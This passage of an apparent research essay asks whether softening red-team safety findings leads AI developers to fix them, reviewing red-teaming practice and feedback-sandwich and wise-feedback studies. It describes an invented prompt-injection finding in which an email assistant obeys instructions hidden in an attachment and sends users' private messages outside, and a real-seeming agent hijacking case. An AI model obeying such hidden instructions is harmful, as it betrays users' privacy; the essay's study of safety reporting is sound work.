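# Does positive framing make AI developers act on unwelcome safety findings?

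## How safety findings reach AI developers, and what softening them means

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. In AI, the testers try to make a model do what its developer does not want, such as giving dangerous instructions or leaking private data. They usually then write a red-team report. Each fault, risk or weak argument it describes is a safety finding, and someone at the company has to decide what to do about it.

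Safety findings are rarely welcome because they mean extra work, sometimes delay a release, and reflect on the people who built the system. People who deliver such news are often advised to put it between two compliments, a technique known as the feedback sandwich. Nobody appears to have tested this advice directly on AI developers by randomly varying the tone of red-team reports and counting the fixes that follow. The closest evidence comes from classrooms, cockpits, audits, website security, and a few documented reviews of AI companies. How well that evidence applies to AI developers depends on how a finding moves through an AI company and on what "softening" means.

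The answer also depends on whether success means acceptance or action, because polite readers accept many findings they never act on. Acceptance is the developer's stated agreement that a finding is correct and matters. Action is a change that somebody can check afterwards, such as a fix, a new test, a delayed release or a corrected document.

### Who writes the findings, and who reads them

Some testers work for the developer. Microsoft's internal red team, for example, based *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) on its work on more than 100 products. Insiders know the system and can readily talk to its engineers, but they share a boss with them. Testers also tend to be junior. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. One described a government project in which six junior testers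 faced seventeen senior engineers, and another belonged to a red team of four part-time interns.

Other testers come from outside, by agreement with the company. OpenAI began using external red-teamers in 2022 with the image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced on-site assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols for disputes and publication. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some agreements of this kind give the company a say over what the evaluator publishes.

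Governments run their own testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both among the company's outside testers, along with METR. UK AISI says it does this work to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared their findings with the company before the release.

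A year later, the exchange had become regular. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that its staff met UK AISI about once a week between May and August 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions daily contact in critical phases. There is little opportunity to soften findings with an opening paragraph when contact is this frequent, and an engineer who has talked to a tester every week for three months already has a fair idea of what the tester thinks of the team.

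Independent researchers have no such relationship with the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. Those who find a channel fill in a form with between 7 and 53 fields, then wait for a reply. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a security report within three business days. Its staff then validate the fault, judge its severity, and ask the reporter to keep the details private while they work on a fix. Independent researchers rely almost entirely on the text of their report, because they may never have a conversation with the developer.

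The engineer who could fix a fault is often not the person who decides whether the model ships. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes a recommendation, leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a holistic judgement in which red-team results are one kind of evidence among several. An executive therefore probably sees a summary of earlier summaries. Someone shortens the text at each handover, and a favourable opening summary is easy to carry forward.

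### From reading to fixing

A reported safety finding has no result unless somebody reads it, understands it, believes it, ranks it against other work, and acts on it.

Developers don't read a safety report that goes to the wrong inbox, and they may not understand one that leaves out basic details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the tester accessed it and the location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Ahmad and colleagues describe a fuller record that includes the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

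Demonstrations do the most to convince developers that a finding is real. In July 2025 CAISI's testers found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought an attacker could do nothing with them. Then they combined the weaknesses with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day, though it chose to publicise this case, so that speed may not be typical. Still, the working attack probably did more for the finding than any choice of wording could have.

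In the ranking step, engineers weigh a report against everything else on their list. A severity rating helps here. This is a label, such as minor, significant or critical, that the writer assigns by stated criteria. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that files every finding automatically with a severity from "Critical" down to "Info", a score for how fully the model complied, and the evidence. Recipients also told Longpre and colleagues that they badly want to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to. Only two of the forms in the comparison, Google's and the one from the coordination centre CERT, include this question.

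Developers' responses to safety findings range from small fixes to redesigns. UK AISI's testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports for OpenAI in 2025, and the company responded to some with engineering fixes and to others with changes in policy enforcement or further training of its filters. Anthropic responded to one finding by redesigning a safeguard's architecture, because a patch would have stopped only the attack that had been reported. Developers also need to check their fixes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists tracking, prioritising and mitigating problems, then verifying that the fix has broken nothing else, and calls red teaming without these steps "performative".

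Praise could help at one of these steps and hurt at another. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers believe 60% of blunt findings and rank 80% of those high enough to fix, so 48% of blunt findings lead to a fix. If praise raises belief to 80% but makes the faults look less urgent, so that engineers rank only 50% of the findings they believe high enough to fix, then 40% lead to a fix. Anyone who surveyed the engineers only about whether they agreed with the findings would wrongly conclude that the praise had worked.

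### One invented finding, written three ways

The following finding is invented, as are the product and the numbers. Testers have examined an AI assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies. The bare version runs:

> In 31 of 50 trials the assistant followed instructions hidden in an attached document and emailed the user's private messages to an outside address.

Here is the same finding in a sandwich:

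> The assistant is a pleasure to use, and the team's care shows throughout. In 31 of 50 trials it followed instructions hidden in an attached document and emailed the user's private messages to an outside address. Overall this is an impressive product, and we look forward to the launch.

And with a severity rating and a deadline:

> Critical: In 31 of 50 trials, the assistant followed instructions hidden in an attached document and emailed the user's private messages to an outside address without the user's knowledge. Fix this and retest before the 14 March release, or release with email sending switched off.

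A security engineer will understand all three versions, but a hurried executive who reads only the first and last lines will learn something different from each. The bare version gives the executive a fault and a number, but no request and no way to tell whether 31 out of 50 is alarming or normal for such products. The executive learns from the sandwich that the testers liked the assistant and expect it to launch. The rated version provides a one-word rating, a date and a choice between two courses of action.

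The rated version differs from the others in tone and also contains more information, so an experiment on softening would have to give every reader the same rating and deadline and vary only the praise. Ratings also don't guarantee action. A developer can dispute a rating, and if a tester marks everything critical, developers will soon ignore the ratings.

### What counts as a positive summary

A positive summary is any favourable content that a writer places before or around a critique. The compliments in the invented sandwich are the crudest kind. They are general praise that a writer could paste into any report, because they contain no information about the fault or the rest of the system. This is the classic sandwich, and the kind that most trials of the method examine.

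Accurately reporting what works is different from softening a finding. Suppose the testers had added that the assistant refused every time they typed the same instructions into the chat window. The result is favourable, but the engineer would also learn from it that the weakness lies in how the assistant handles attachments, so leaving it out would make the report worse. Readers could still make too much of it. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does, and that people nevertheless tend to take it as a guarantee. "It refused every time" covers only the attempts these testers made, with the methods they had.

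The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside reviews in which the assessor checks the developer's reasoning and looks for claims that go further than the evidence. Such a reviewer may well think that a model is safe enough to release but that two of the five arguments for releasing it are poor. The developer needs to know that the reviewer agrees with the main conclusion, and hiding this would be misleading, but an impatient executive could go ahead on the strength of that agreement alone.

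All three kinds can cause dilution, a drop in how serious the reader takes the finding to be. But a writer can delete general praise at no cost to accuracy, which is not true of the other two. Advice to "cut the positives" or "lead with the positives" is therefore too coarse to be of much use in a technical report. (In some red-teaming research "framing" means the instructions given to testers, whose effect on attack success Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured, and that is a different question.)

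### Does softening help, hurt or hardly matter?

People who favour softening argue that a finding threatens somebody's work, and that people under threat look for reasons to disbelieve. The interviews by Ren and colleagues contain many examples of this defensiveness. A tester of a virtual make-up and clothing app described a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides. Another, whose team had got into the back end of a weather-prediction system, said that leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A few warm sentences take little effort to write, so they are worthwhile if they get a finding past that reaction. The tester will also need the same people's cooperation next time. Milder vocabulary may even widen what a team is willing to look for. A product manager in school education said that his team calls misleading content "not good" rather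 than "harmful", but still tests for it.

The objection to softening a finding is that it hides the message from readers who would rather not receive it. A company weeks from a launch wants to hear that its product is ready, and a favourable opening gives it that message. It also matters who asks for the softening, because they may not be trying to get faults fixed. One tester told Ren and colleagues that his boss had implied early on that the red team should not be too harsh on the defending engineers, and by the fifth day was hinting that the team should let them win, to avoid trouble later.

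On a third view, framing matters little, and incentives, timing and authority decide whether developers act on a finding. Eleven of the interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when any deep fault is expensive to fix. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the same finding would presumably cost far less to act on during research. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained that the company did not want to be the least compliant firm on AI safety and would aim to be the second least. In the weather case, the defending team had no means of repairing the flaw, however the finding was framed.

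Authority can come from rules agreed beforehand. Red teams in ordinary computer security agree with the host on expectations for disclosure, repair and publication before they begin, whereas AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanism, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). Authority can also come from the power to say no. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, that the committee twice formally requested a delay of models.

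This third view seems right about the expensive cases, but incentives and wording both matter when findings are ranked. A committee with the power to delay a model still has to notice the reason for doing so, and it will usually read about that reason in somebody's summary.

The views make different predictions. If softening works by lowering defensiveness, softened reports should lead to more fixes that an outsider can verify. If softening mainly dilutes the message, they should lead to fewer, though developers may reply more warmly and accept more of the findings. If incentives alone determine what gets fixed, tone should make no visible difference among findings that are equally severe, take equal work to fix and arrive at similar times. The answer may vary by finding. Wording can matter most when the fix takes little work and one engineer can decide on it, and least when the fix would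 postpone a launch that executives have already announced.

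## Trials of the feedback sandwich

The arguments for and against softening apply to the feedback sandwich too, and its opponents add that people learn the pattern and expect criticism as soon as they hear the first compliment. For decades neither side had much data. Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, note that Time's business site recommended the technique in November 2012 and ran an article against it less than six months later.

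A few researchers have tested the feedback sandwich, nearly always on students. Their results are more mixed than its supporters or critics tend to admit. Only one study gave all participants the same criticism, randomly assigned some to receive praise as well, and measured what they did next.

### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

Feedback can lower performance, with or without praise. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes, covering 23,663 observations, from studies in which people were told something about how they were doing on a task. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer past about 66% of the people who got no feedback. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Neither chance variation between samples nor whether the feedback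 was positive or negative explained this.

Kluger and DeNisi explained this with feedback intervention theory. They argued that feedback works less well the further it moves people's attention up a hierarchy, from the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, to themselves. A programmer who hears that a function crashes on empty input will look at the function. If she hears that she is careless, she may think about her reputation instead of fixing the function.

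The same reasoning applies to compliments, which can also turn people's attention to themselves. In the invented report on the email assistant, "the team's care shows throughout" is about the team, while a line explaining that the assistant refused the same instructions when testers typed them into the chat window is about the product. If the theory is right, the compliment should do less good than the technical remark, and it may do some harm. General encouragement might make readers think about themselves, or it might only make them try harder, which is the middle level and less of a problem. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary and said that the nature of the task also changes the results, in ways that researchers still understood poorly. So the theory is a reason to be suspicious of praise for people, but trials are needed to test that suspicion.

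### Liking a sandwich and using it

Early research on the order of praise and criticism mostly measured people's opinions. Henley and DiGennaro Reed criticize Davies and Jacobs (1985), for example, for having participants rate how credible and desirable four feedback sequences were without measuring anyone's performance.

*Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance* (Parkes, Abercrombie and McCarty, 2013) studied third-year medical students who gave each other written feedback on their patient notes, the records doctors write after seeing a patient. In the first study, 20 students rated feedback for qualities such as how clear it was and how respected it made them feel. According to *Feedback Sandwiches*, from the newsletter Voohy on Leadership, they found full sandwiches more useful than "open-faced" ones, which had praise at only one end, or no sandwich at all. The substance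 of the praise did not seem to matter to them.

In the second study, Parkes and colleagues reviewed the feedback that 350 students had received over five years. Neither a full sandwich nor an open-faced one on one assignment was associated with better work on the next, although the students thought that sandwiches improved their later performance.

That is the largest sample in any of these studies, but nobody seems to have assigned the sandwiches at random. Classmates probably praise good notes more readily than bad ones, and students who write good notes have less room to improve, which could hide a benefit. Able students also tend to do well again whatever feedback they get, which could hide a harm. The null result is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The students' confidence is still striking, because they had no better data than the researchers.

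Critics' explanation is that the praise dilutes the criticism. The University of Tasmania's *Feedback sandwiches affect student perceptions but not performance*, a summary for people who supervise trainee clinicians, mentions this objection and the worry that mixed messages confuse people. Parkes and colleagues' data fit the dilution explanation, but they fit equally well with praise having no effect on later work.

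Students don't even reliably prefer the sandwich. *The use of feedback in teaching undergraduate dental students* compares it with "Ask-Tell-Ask", in which the teacher asks for the student's own view, gives feedback, and then asks again. Out of a possible 26, the 34 students in the sandwich group gave their feedback an average score of 24.7, and the 35 in the other group gave theirs 23.2, a difference that chance could easily produce. Scores so close to the maximum can't show much about which method is better. The researchers had also dropped, on statistical grounds, the three questions about discomfort and threat, where a sandwich would be most likely to make a difference.

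A tester can learn about as little from a developer's friendly reply to a sandwiched report, which is evidence of acceptance at best.

### A trial in which empty praise helped

The best evidence in favour of the sandwich comes from a maths test. Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik (2020), in *Sandwich feedback*, gave 91 university students 12 secondary-school problems. When time ran out, they divided the students at random into three groups. One group read on-screen feedback describing the mistakes in their methods and solutions. Another read the same corrections between two general positive statements unrelated to how well the student had done. The last group got no feedback. Everyone then had ten minutes to prepare for a second set of similar problems.

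The students who got the sandwich spent more of the ten minutes preparing than either of the other groups. They also solved more of the second set.

Published summaries of this trial contradict its results. Prochazka and colleagues reported a benefit on both of their measures, but Dolan, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *Sandwich With a Side of Motivation*, cite the trial as evidence that the sandwich may not influence later performance. In their discussion, they also use it to argue that the method's success is confined to the popular press. A reader who relied on the later paper would conclude that no trial had found a benefit.

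The experiment measured both effort, as preparation time, and performance, as test scores. Praise may well have raised scores by making students prepare longer. But the experimenters did not control preparation time, so the students could also have done better because they were calmer or more confident during the test. Prochazka and colleagues say that explaining the mechanism will take further experiments. They also can't tell whether the sandwich order mattered or whether positive words in any position would have worked as well.

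This was a cleaner test than any other trial of the sandwich, because the corrections were identical and only the praise varied. The sandwich group took their mistakes more seriously and prepared more, the opposite of what we would expect if praise diluted the corrections. The result also fits poorly with a simple reading of Kluger and DeNisi's theory, since general praise unrelated to the work seems likely to distract people from it. Perhaps the praise motivated them instead. *Well Done!*, a paper on mental arithmetic, cites studies with a similar result, in which people performed better after hearing that they had beaten others, even when this was false.

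A tester could not honestly copy the method. False praise from a computer does students little harm, but a safety report containing unfounded praise may reach someone deciding on a release. The trial had about 30 students in each group and used a single kind of task, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone bases a reporting policy on it.

### Whether the criticism should come first

In most of the other experiments, everybody received both praise and criticism, and only the order varied. These experiments therefore test only whether a positive opening matters.

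Henley and DiGennaro Reed had eight undergraduates each fold brochures, stuff envelopes, collate training manuals and file timesheets in five-minute sessions. Each student got no feedback on one job and feedback in a different order on each of the other three, with the criticism first, in the middle (the sandwich) or last. The feedback always contained one specific compliment ("I like how you kept the brochures in a neat pile"), one general compliment and one correction. Half the students heard it just before their next session on the job, and half just after each session. The researchers measured how much each student's average speed over the last three sessions differed from their speed at the start.

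| Feedback | Heard before the next session | Heard after each session |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism, praise, praise | −1.9% | +3.4% |
| Praise, criticism, praise (the sandwich) | −9.4% | −1.1% |
| Praise, praise, criticism | −19.8% | −14.2% |
| No feedback | +6.8% | −17.8% |

In both columns, the later the criticism came, the worse the students did on average. Henley and DiGennaro Reed suggest that people may focus mostly on whatever comes first. That would matter a good deal for safety reports that executives skim.

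The data are too thin to support it. Nobody received feedback on the job in the bottom row, so the timing of feedback should have made no difference there, yet the two columns' averages are almost 25 points apart. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst orders of feedback in either column. With four people per column, one student's bad week or dislike of filing can move an average a long way. The researchers also left out the sessions in which one student kept stopping her filing, unprompted, to alphabetize the folders. Three students did best with criticism first, two with the sandwich, two with no feedback and one with criticism last.

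The outcome measure is also odd, because the corrections were about quality, such as making sure the timesheets faced forward, while the researchers measured speed. A student who followed the advice might slow down, and the table would show this as a failure. Henley and DiGennaro Reed acknowledge the problem and say that both speed and quality improved in some cases.

Kinne (2023), in *Good or Bad News First?*, ran a much larger experiment on the order of good and bad news, with students at the University of Munich who were about to take a business or economics exam. She registered her main analyses in advance, which limits a researcher's freedom to pick flattering results later. A week before the exam, the students answered five practice questions, each on a different topic from the course. Four days later, 181 of them learned their best and worst topics, in random order. The good news came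 with a green thumbs-up and "This is your personal strength, great!", and the bad news with a red thumbs-down and "This is your personal weakness, what a pity!" Another 44 students got no feedback at that point.

Students who heard the good news first were more motivated to study afterwards, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Hearing the good news first prevented a loss of motivation but did little to raise it. Students who began with the bad news lost motivation and did not fully regain it when the good news arrived a few minutes later. The estimate falls to 0.22 and is no longer statistically significant without controls for students' prior motivation and ability, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The day after the exam, students who had heard the good news first still felt much better about the feedback.

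The groups' results were about the same. The good-news-first group did very slightly worse on ten further practice questions, answered straight after the feedback, and very slightly better in the exam, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Only 140 of the 181 students reported their grades, and those who had failed seem to have been less likely to do so. In one of the two courses, about half of all candidates failed, compared with 23% of those who reported their grades. Kinne calculates that her data rule out an exam benefit larger than about 0.36 standard deviations. A small benefit is still possible, but she would have needed between 800 and 2,500 students to detect it.

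The one exception depended on which topics came up in the exam. Among students whose worst topic happened to appear, those who had heard the good news first did better by about 0.6 standard deviations. Among the rest, those who had heard it first did worse by about 0.4. Kinne presents this as exploratory. She suggests that students who had kept up their motivation coped better when their weak topic appeared, and were more frustrated when they had worked on it for nothing. Her explanation is reasonable, but patterns like this also turn up by chance when a researcher splits 140 people into smaller groups.

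The study plan is the part of Kinne's experiment closest to a developer's situation, because it resembles the ranking step at an AI company. She asked the students to choose exactly three course topics to concentrate on in their remaining time, and asked again after each piece of feedback. After the bad news, students put their worst topic on the list, about equally in both groups. So a positive opening neither weakened nor strengthened the effect of the criticism on students' priorities.

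But Kinne made her criticism very hard to miss by giving it its own screen, a red thumb and the word "weakness", which together worked roughly like a severity rating. Her result suggests that praise is harmless when the criticism beside it is clearly labelled. It is much less informative about a fault described in the fourth paragraph of a long report, or about a critic who softens the criticism itself, which none of these experimenters did.

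The praise itself also affected the plan, since students who learned which topic was their best took it off the list. That was sensible with an exam in three days. A developer who reads that one safeguard held up well would probably likewise move engineers elsewhere, which is a mistake if the testers barely tried to break it.

Dolan and colleagues also tested whether order matters. They asked 155 American undergraduates to imagine scoring 60% on a paper, then showed them two compliments and a correction ("Your understanding of the content is incorrect") in one of six arrangements. Students who saw a sandwich reported no more motivation than those who saw the other orders. Two reasons to discount this result are that the grade was imaginary and that the researchers adjusted for how positive and negative the students felt. If a sandwich motivates people by making them feel better, comparing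 only people who feel equally good will miss the effect.

### The case for the sandwich on this evidence

A defender of the sandwich could argue that praise adds only a few sentences and sometimes helps. When Prochazka and colleagues added praise to fixed corrections, students worked longer and scored higher. When Kinne put the praise first, students stayed more motivated and were just as likely to turn to their weak topic. Parkes and colleagues found neither benefit nor harm, and they seem not to have assigned the praise at random. The only data in which the sandwich did worse than another order come from eight people stuffing envelopes. On this reading, the popular warning that praise obscures the message has very little experimental support, at least where the message is short and plain.

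That argument is better than the sandwich's critics usually allow, and it suggests that a positive summary would be most useful early in a relationship. *Guidelines*, a review of feedback methods in clinical education, reports that teachers think the sandwich helps most at that delicate stage and is unnecessary once the relationship is solid, but that evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. If the teachers are right, an independent researcher writing to an AI company for the first time has more reason to open warmly than a government tester who talks to the same engineers every week.

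However, the case for expecting more action from a positive summary depends almost entirely on one trial, by Prochazka and colleagues. Kinne's students each received either both good and bad news or neither, so her experiment can't show that including praise is better than leaving it out. It does show that when a critic includes praise, putting it first keeps people's spirits up.

### From students to AI developers

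It is doubtful that these results apply to AI developers, and the participants' age is the least important reason. The students were working on their own skills. A student who ignores a correction gets a worse mark, so once she believes it she has a motive to act on it, and she can study more without anyone's permission. An engineer who believes a safety finding may still have to ask for time to address it, and perhaps for a later release date. Much of the harm from an unfixed fault would also fall on users and strangers. The kind of extra motivation that Prochazka and colleagues produced might lead an engineer to examine a fault for longer, but it would not delay a launch.

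Except in the Munich exam, the stakes were also low, and nobody lost money or standing by agreeing with the feedback. Students in the maths trial had ten minutes set aside for preparation and presumably little else to do in that time. Those in the envelope trial were earning extra course credit.

Most importantly, the students had almost no reason to argue, because they could check whether an algebra answer was wrong. Developers often have room to dispute a safety finding. They can say that no real attacker would go to such trouble, or that another safeguard would catch the attempt. *The future of feedback*, a study of feedback at work, opens with a made-up case closer to theirs. A salesman with award-winning results hears that he treats customers in a cavalier way and is intolerant towards employees. He resists, and a year later nothing has changed. He has heard plenty of true praise, but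 it may even help him dismiss the criticism, because his results seem to prove that his methods work. A company with a popular AI model could easily reason the same way.

Experience may also change how people respond to the sandwich. A guest writer for The Learning Scientists (2016), who had run more than 30 experiments on feedback, calls it a myth that people don't want negative feedback and argues that experts seek it out. Many security engineers are experts in this sense and would probably skip the compliments to look for the steps to reproduce the fault, in which case a sandwich would neither help nor harm them. Managers further from the work may respond more like the students, and they are also more likely to decide what ships.

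Prochazka, Kinne and Dolan also each tested only a single round of feedback, while a tester may send the same developer a dozen reports in a year. By the fifth, the developer will expect the pleasant first paragraph and either skip it or take it as a sign of bad news. Henley and DiGennaro Reed's students did hear feedback sandwiches repeatedly, and worked slightly slower than they had at the start, but eight students are too few to show whether repetition makes the sandwich less effective.

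No trial of the sandwich included people who suspected the critic's motives, a suspicion that is common in AI safety. Developers may think an outside tester wants publicity, and testers may think the developer wants a clean report. Psychologists who study mentoring have compared ordinary praise with an explicit statement of high standards among students who had grounds for distrust.

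## Criticism with high standards and trust: the mentor experiments

Someone who distrusts a critic can explain away almost any criticism. In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) studied this problem with Black American students and a white reviewer. The students know the stereotype that Black people are less able academically, so when a white teacher marks an essay harshly, they can't easily tell whether the essay or the teacher's prejudice is to blame. Psychologists call this attributional ambiguity. A student who wrongly blames prejudice misses useful advice, but it is also reasonable to hesitate before doing more work for someone who may already have made up their mind.

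Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* that teachers sometimes soften or withhold criticism of students from disadvantaged groups, which deprives those students of a chance to improve. When teachers do criticise a student and the student doesn't act on it, they may conclude that the student doesn't care about school.

### Three openings for one critique

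In the first experiment, 45 Black and 48 white undergraduates each wrote a letter commending a favourite teacher, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Teacher-made assessment strategies* (2015). They believed that a journal would publish the best letters. The researchers gave students reason to suspect racial bias by having them attach photographs and giving the reviewer a recognisably white name, according to *Word to the Wise* (Manning, 2018), a law professor's article that reprints the feedback. In fact, the reviewer marked the letters without knowing anyone's race.

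Every student received handwritten corrections, specific suggestions and the same long critique, in which the reviewer called the letter "vague and rambling" and asked for more detail about the teacher. One group received only this feedback. For a second group, the reviewer opened with "Overall, nice job" and complimented the student's enthusiasm, ideas and good points.

The third group read a different opening. The reviewer granted that the letter was articulate and "okay as far as it goes", but had "serious reservations" about whether it met the standard that really counted, publication in the journal. The reviewer then explained that such critical comments wouldn't be worth giving to a student who couldn't meet that standard. Psychologists call this combination of high standards and assurance "wise feedback". These students got the harshest verdict of the three groups, so wise feedback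 isn't just a gentler sandwich.

Black students who received only criticism rated the reviewer as more biased than white students did, and they were less motivated to revise. Both gaps were smaller but remained among students who also received praise, and disappeared among those who received wise feedback. Black students in the wise feedback group rated the reviewer as slightly less biased than white students did, and they were significantly more motivated than Black students in either of the other groups. Cohen and colleagues thought the comparisons among Black students were more informative than those with white students, because white students may have taken "biased" to mean personally hostile.

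It is unclear whether the praise helped. Manning says it narrowed the gaps between Black and white students. But *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), which Cohen later co-wrote, reports that praise did not improve Black students' responses compared with criticism alone. Both accounts could be right if the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. General praise did raise scores in the maths trial of the sandwich, perhaps because participants had no reason to suspect a computer of prejudice.

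The second experiment separated the two parts of the wise opening. Some students read the same reservations about publication, but the reviewer attributed the effort to a commitment to the journal's quality and did not mention the student's potential. This removed the gap in perceived bias, but Black students' motivation improved only when the reviewer added the assurance about their potential. White students were about equally motivated whichever version they read. In a further study, which Yeager and colleagues summarise, telling students only that they could "do better" did not help.

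It seems that the high standard gives the student an innocent explanation for the criticism, and the assurance gives her a reason to think that more work will help.

### Why explaining a motive can do more than praise

A suspicious reader wants to know why this critic is making this complaint. Praise doesn't answer that, because a prejudiced or merely polite reviewer can also write "nice job". Yeager and colleagues argue that students may even take praise for mediocre work as a sign of low expectations, which is what they feared. In the wise opening, the reviewer explains that they are holding the letter to a demanding standard and wrote the comments because they believe the student can meet it. The detailed comments make that explanation easier to believe.

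Praise can also mislead readers who trust the critic. In the literature review of *Feedback Receptivity From People in Power Reduces Gender, Sexual Orientation, and Disability*, Lombard, Weltzien and colleagues (2025) note that a general "Good job!" can improve performance but can reduce motivation if people take it to mean they have nearly reached their goal.

Psychologists have also tried to make people less defensive without changing the criticism. In self-affirmation exercises, students write in class about values that matter to them, such as religion or art, at stressful points in the school year. Yeager, Walton and Cohen (2013) report that these exercises raise the grades of students who face negative stereotypes. The exercises are meant to make a setback in one area hurt less by having people think about what else they care about. They differ from praise because the students choose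 the subject and nobody evaluates them. Such an exercise would be hard to arrange for executives before they read a red-team report.

### Whether pupils revised their essays

The 1999 experiments measured what students said about the reviewer and their own motivation, which is closer to measuring whether they accepted the criticism than whether they acted on it. Yeager and colleagues measured action more directly by counting revisions in real classrooms.

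Their first experiment involved 44 seventh-graders, mostly aged 12 or 13, at a suburban American middle school where nearly all the teachers were white. Half the pupils were Black and half were white. Each wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers commented as they normally would, marking about eight errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar per essay. The researchers then attached one of two notes at random. The teachers had handwritten both notes in advance and did not know which one each pupil received. In the wise note, the teacher gave this reason for the comments: "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the plain note, the reason was "so that you'll have feedback on your paper".

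Pupils had about a week to hand in an optional revision. A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new pupils and the same three teachers, but this time the teachers required a revision and graded it out of 15.

| Outcome | Plain note | Wise note |
|---|---|---|
| Black pupils who revised, first experiment | 27% (3 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |
| White pupils who revised, first experiment | 64% (7 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |
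| Black pupils' average score, second experiment | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| White pupils' average score, second experiment | 11.6 | 12.1 |

After adjusting for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft, Yeager and colleagues estimate that the note raised Black pupils' revision rate from 17% to 71%, and white pupils' from 62% to 87%. Only the increase among Black pupils was statistically significant. That increase reflects a difference of four children. By a simple test on the unadjusted counts, a gap this large among Black pupils would appear about one time in five if the note had no effect. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the data don't establish that the note helped Black pupils more than white ones.

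The second experiment produced the result most relevant to safety findings, because its measure was almost a count of fixes. Among the 35 pupils who handed in a revision, those with the wise note made an average of 4.9 of the corrections their teachers had suggested, compared with 2.6 for the others. The increase was significant for both Black and white pupils. The teachers' comments in both groups already included ordinary encouragement, such as "Very thoughtful paragraph", so the reason the wise note gave for the criticism seems to have made the difference.

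The pupils' trust in their school also mattered. Over the previous year or more, they had rated statements such as whether teachers treated them fairly. Among Black pupils who got the plain note in the second experiment, those who trusted the school more wrote much better revisions (a correlation of 0.79), but among those who got the wise note, trust was almost unrelated to revision quality (0.06). The wise note mainly helped the distrustful pupils, as expected if it works by removing suspicion. These correlations come from groups of about ten pupils, but the first experiment showed a similar pattern.

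In a third experiment, the researchers tried to change how students interpreted teachers' comments, without changing the comments themselves. At a New York high school, 76 students took part in a computer session, where some read testimonials, supposedly from older students, explaining that teachers criticise people they believe in. By the end of the term, Black students who had read the testimonials had grades about 3.7 points higher, out of 100, than Black students in the control groups. The effect on white students was smaller and not significant. If this result is right, people who already have a charitable explanation for criticism may not need to hear one each time.

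### Attempts to repeat the result

All three experiments were small. Yeager and colleagues' own calculation implies that, even if the effects were as large as they appeared, there was only about a 35% chance that all three would give significant results, so results this consistent were somewhat lucky.

Later evidence is not very reassuring. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) reports what its authors call the first conceptual replication. They randomly gave 94 undergraduates a wise message or a control message and did not find the earlier benefits. Trust was high in both groups throughout, so there may have been little suspicion to remove. That explanation fits the theory, but it would also be a convenient excuse if the original effect were a fluke. A study of students who distrusted their teachers would be a stronger test.

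Kalkstein and colleagues are more optimistic and describe the benefits as potentially "transformative", though they say the evidence comes from laboratory and small-scale field experiments. Their own project, which trains teachers to give wise feedback, shows that the idea has spread. But its pilot had 36 teachers and no control group, so it can't show whether pupils act on criticism more often.

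### When the recipient is an AI company

Developers are not victims of racial stereotypes, but they can have their own reasons to doubt a critic. Apart from publicity, an outside tester might want the company to slow down, whatever the tests show. People generally resist criticism of their group more when it comes from an outsider, because they consider it less constructive and less legitimate, according to Ireland, Turner and colleagues, in *They Have a Point*. A tester who explains the purpose of a finding may overcome some of that resistance. Here is how the testers of the invented email assistant might do so:

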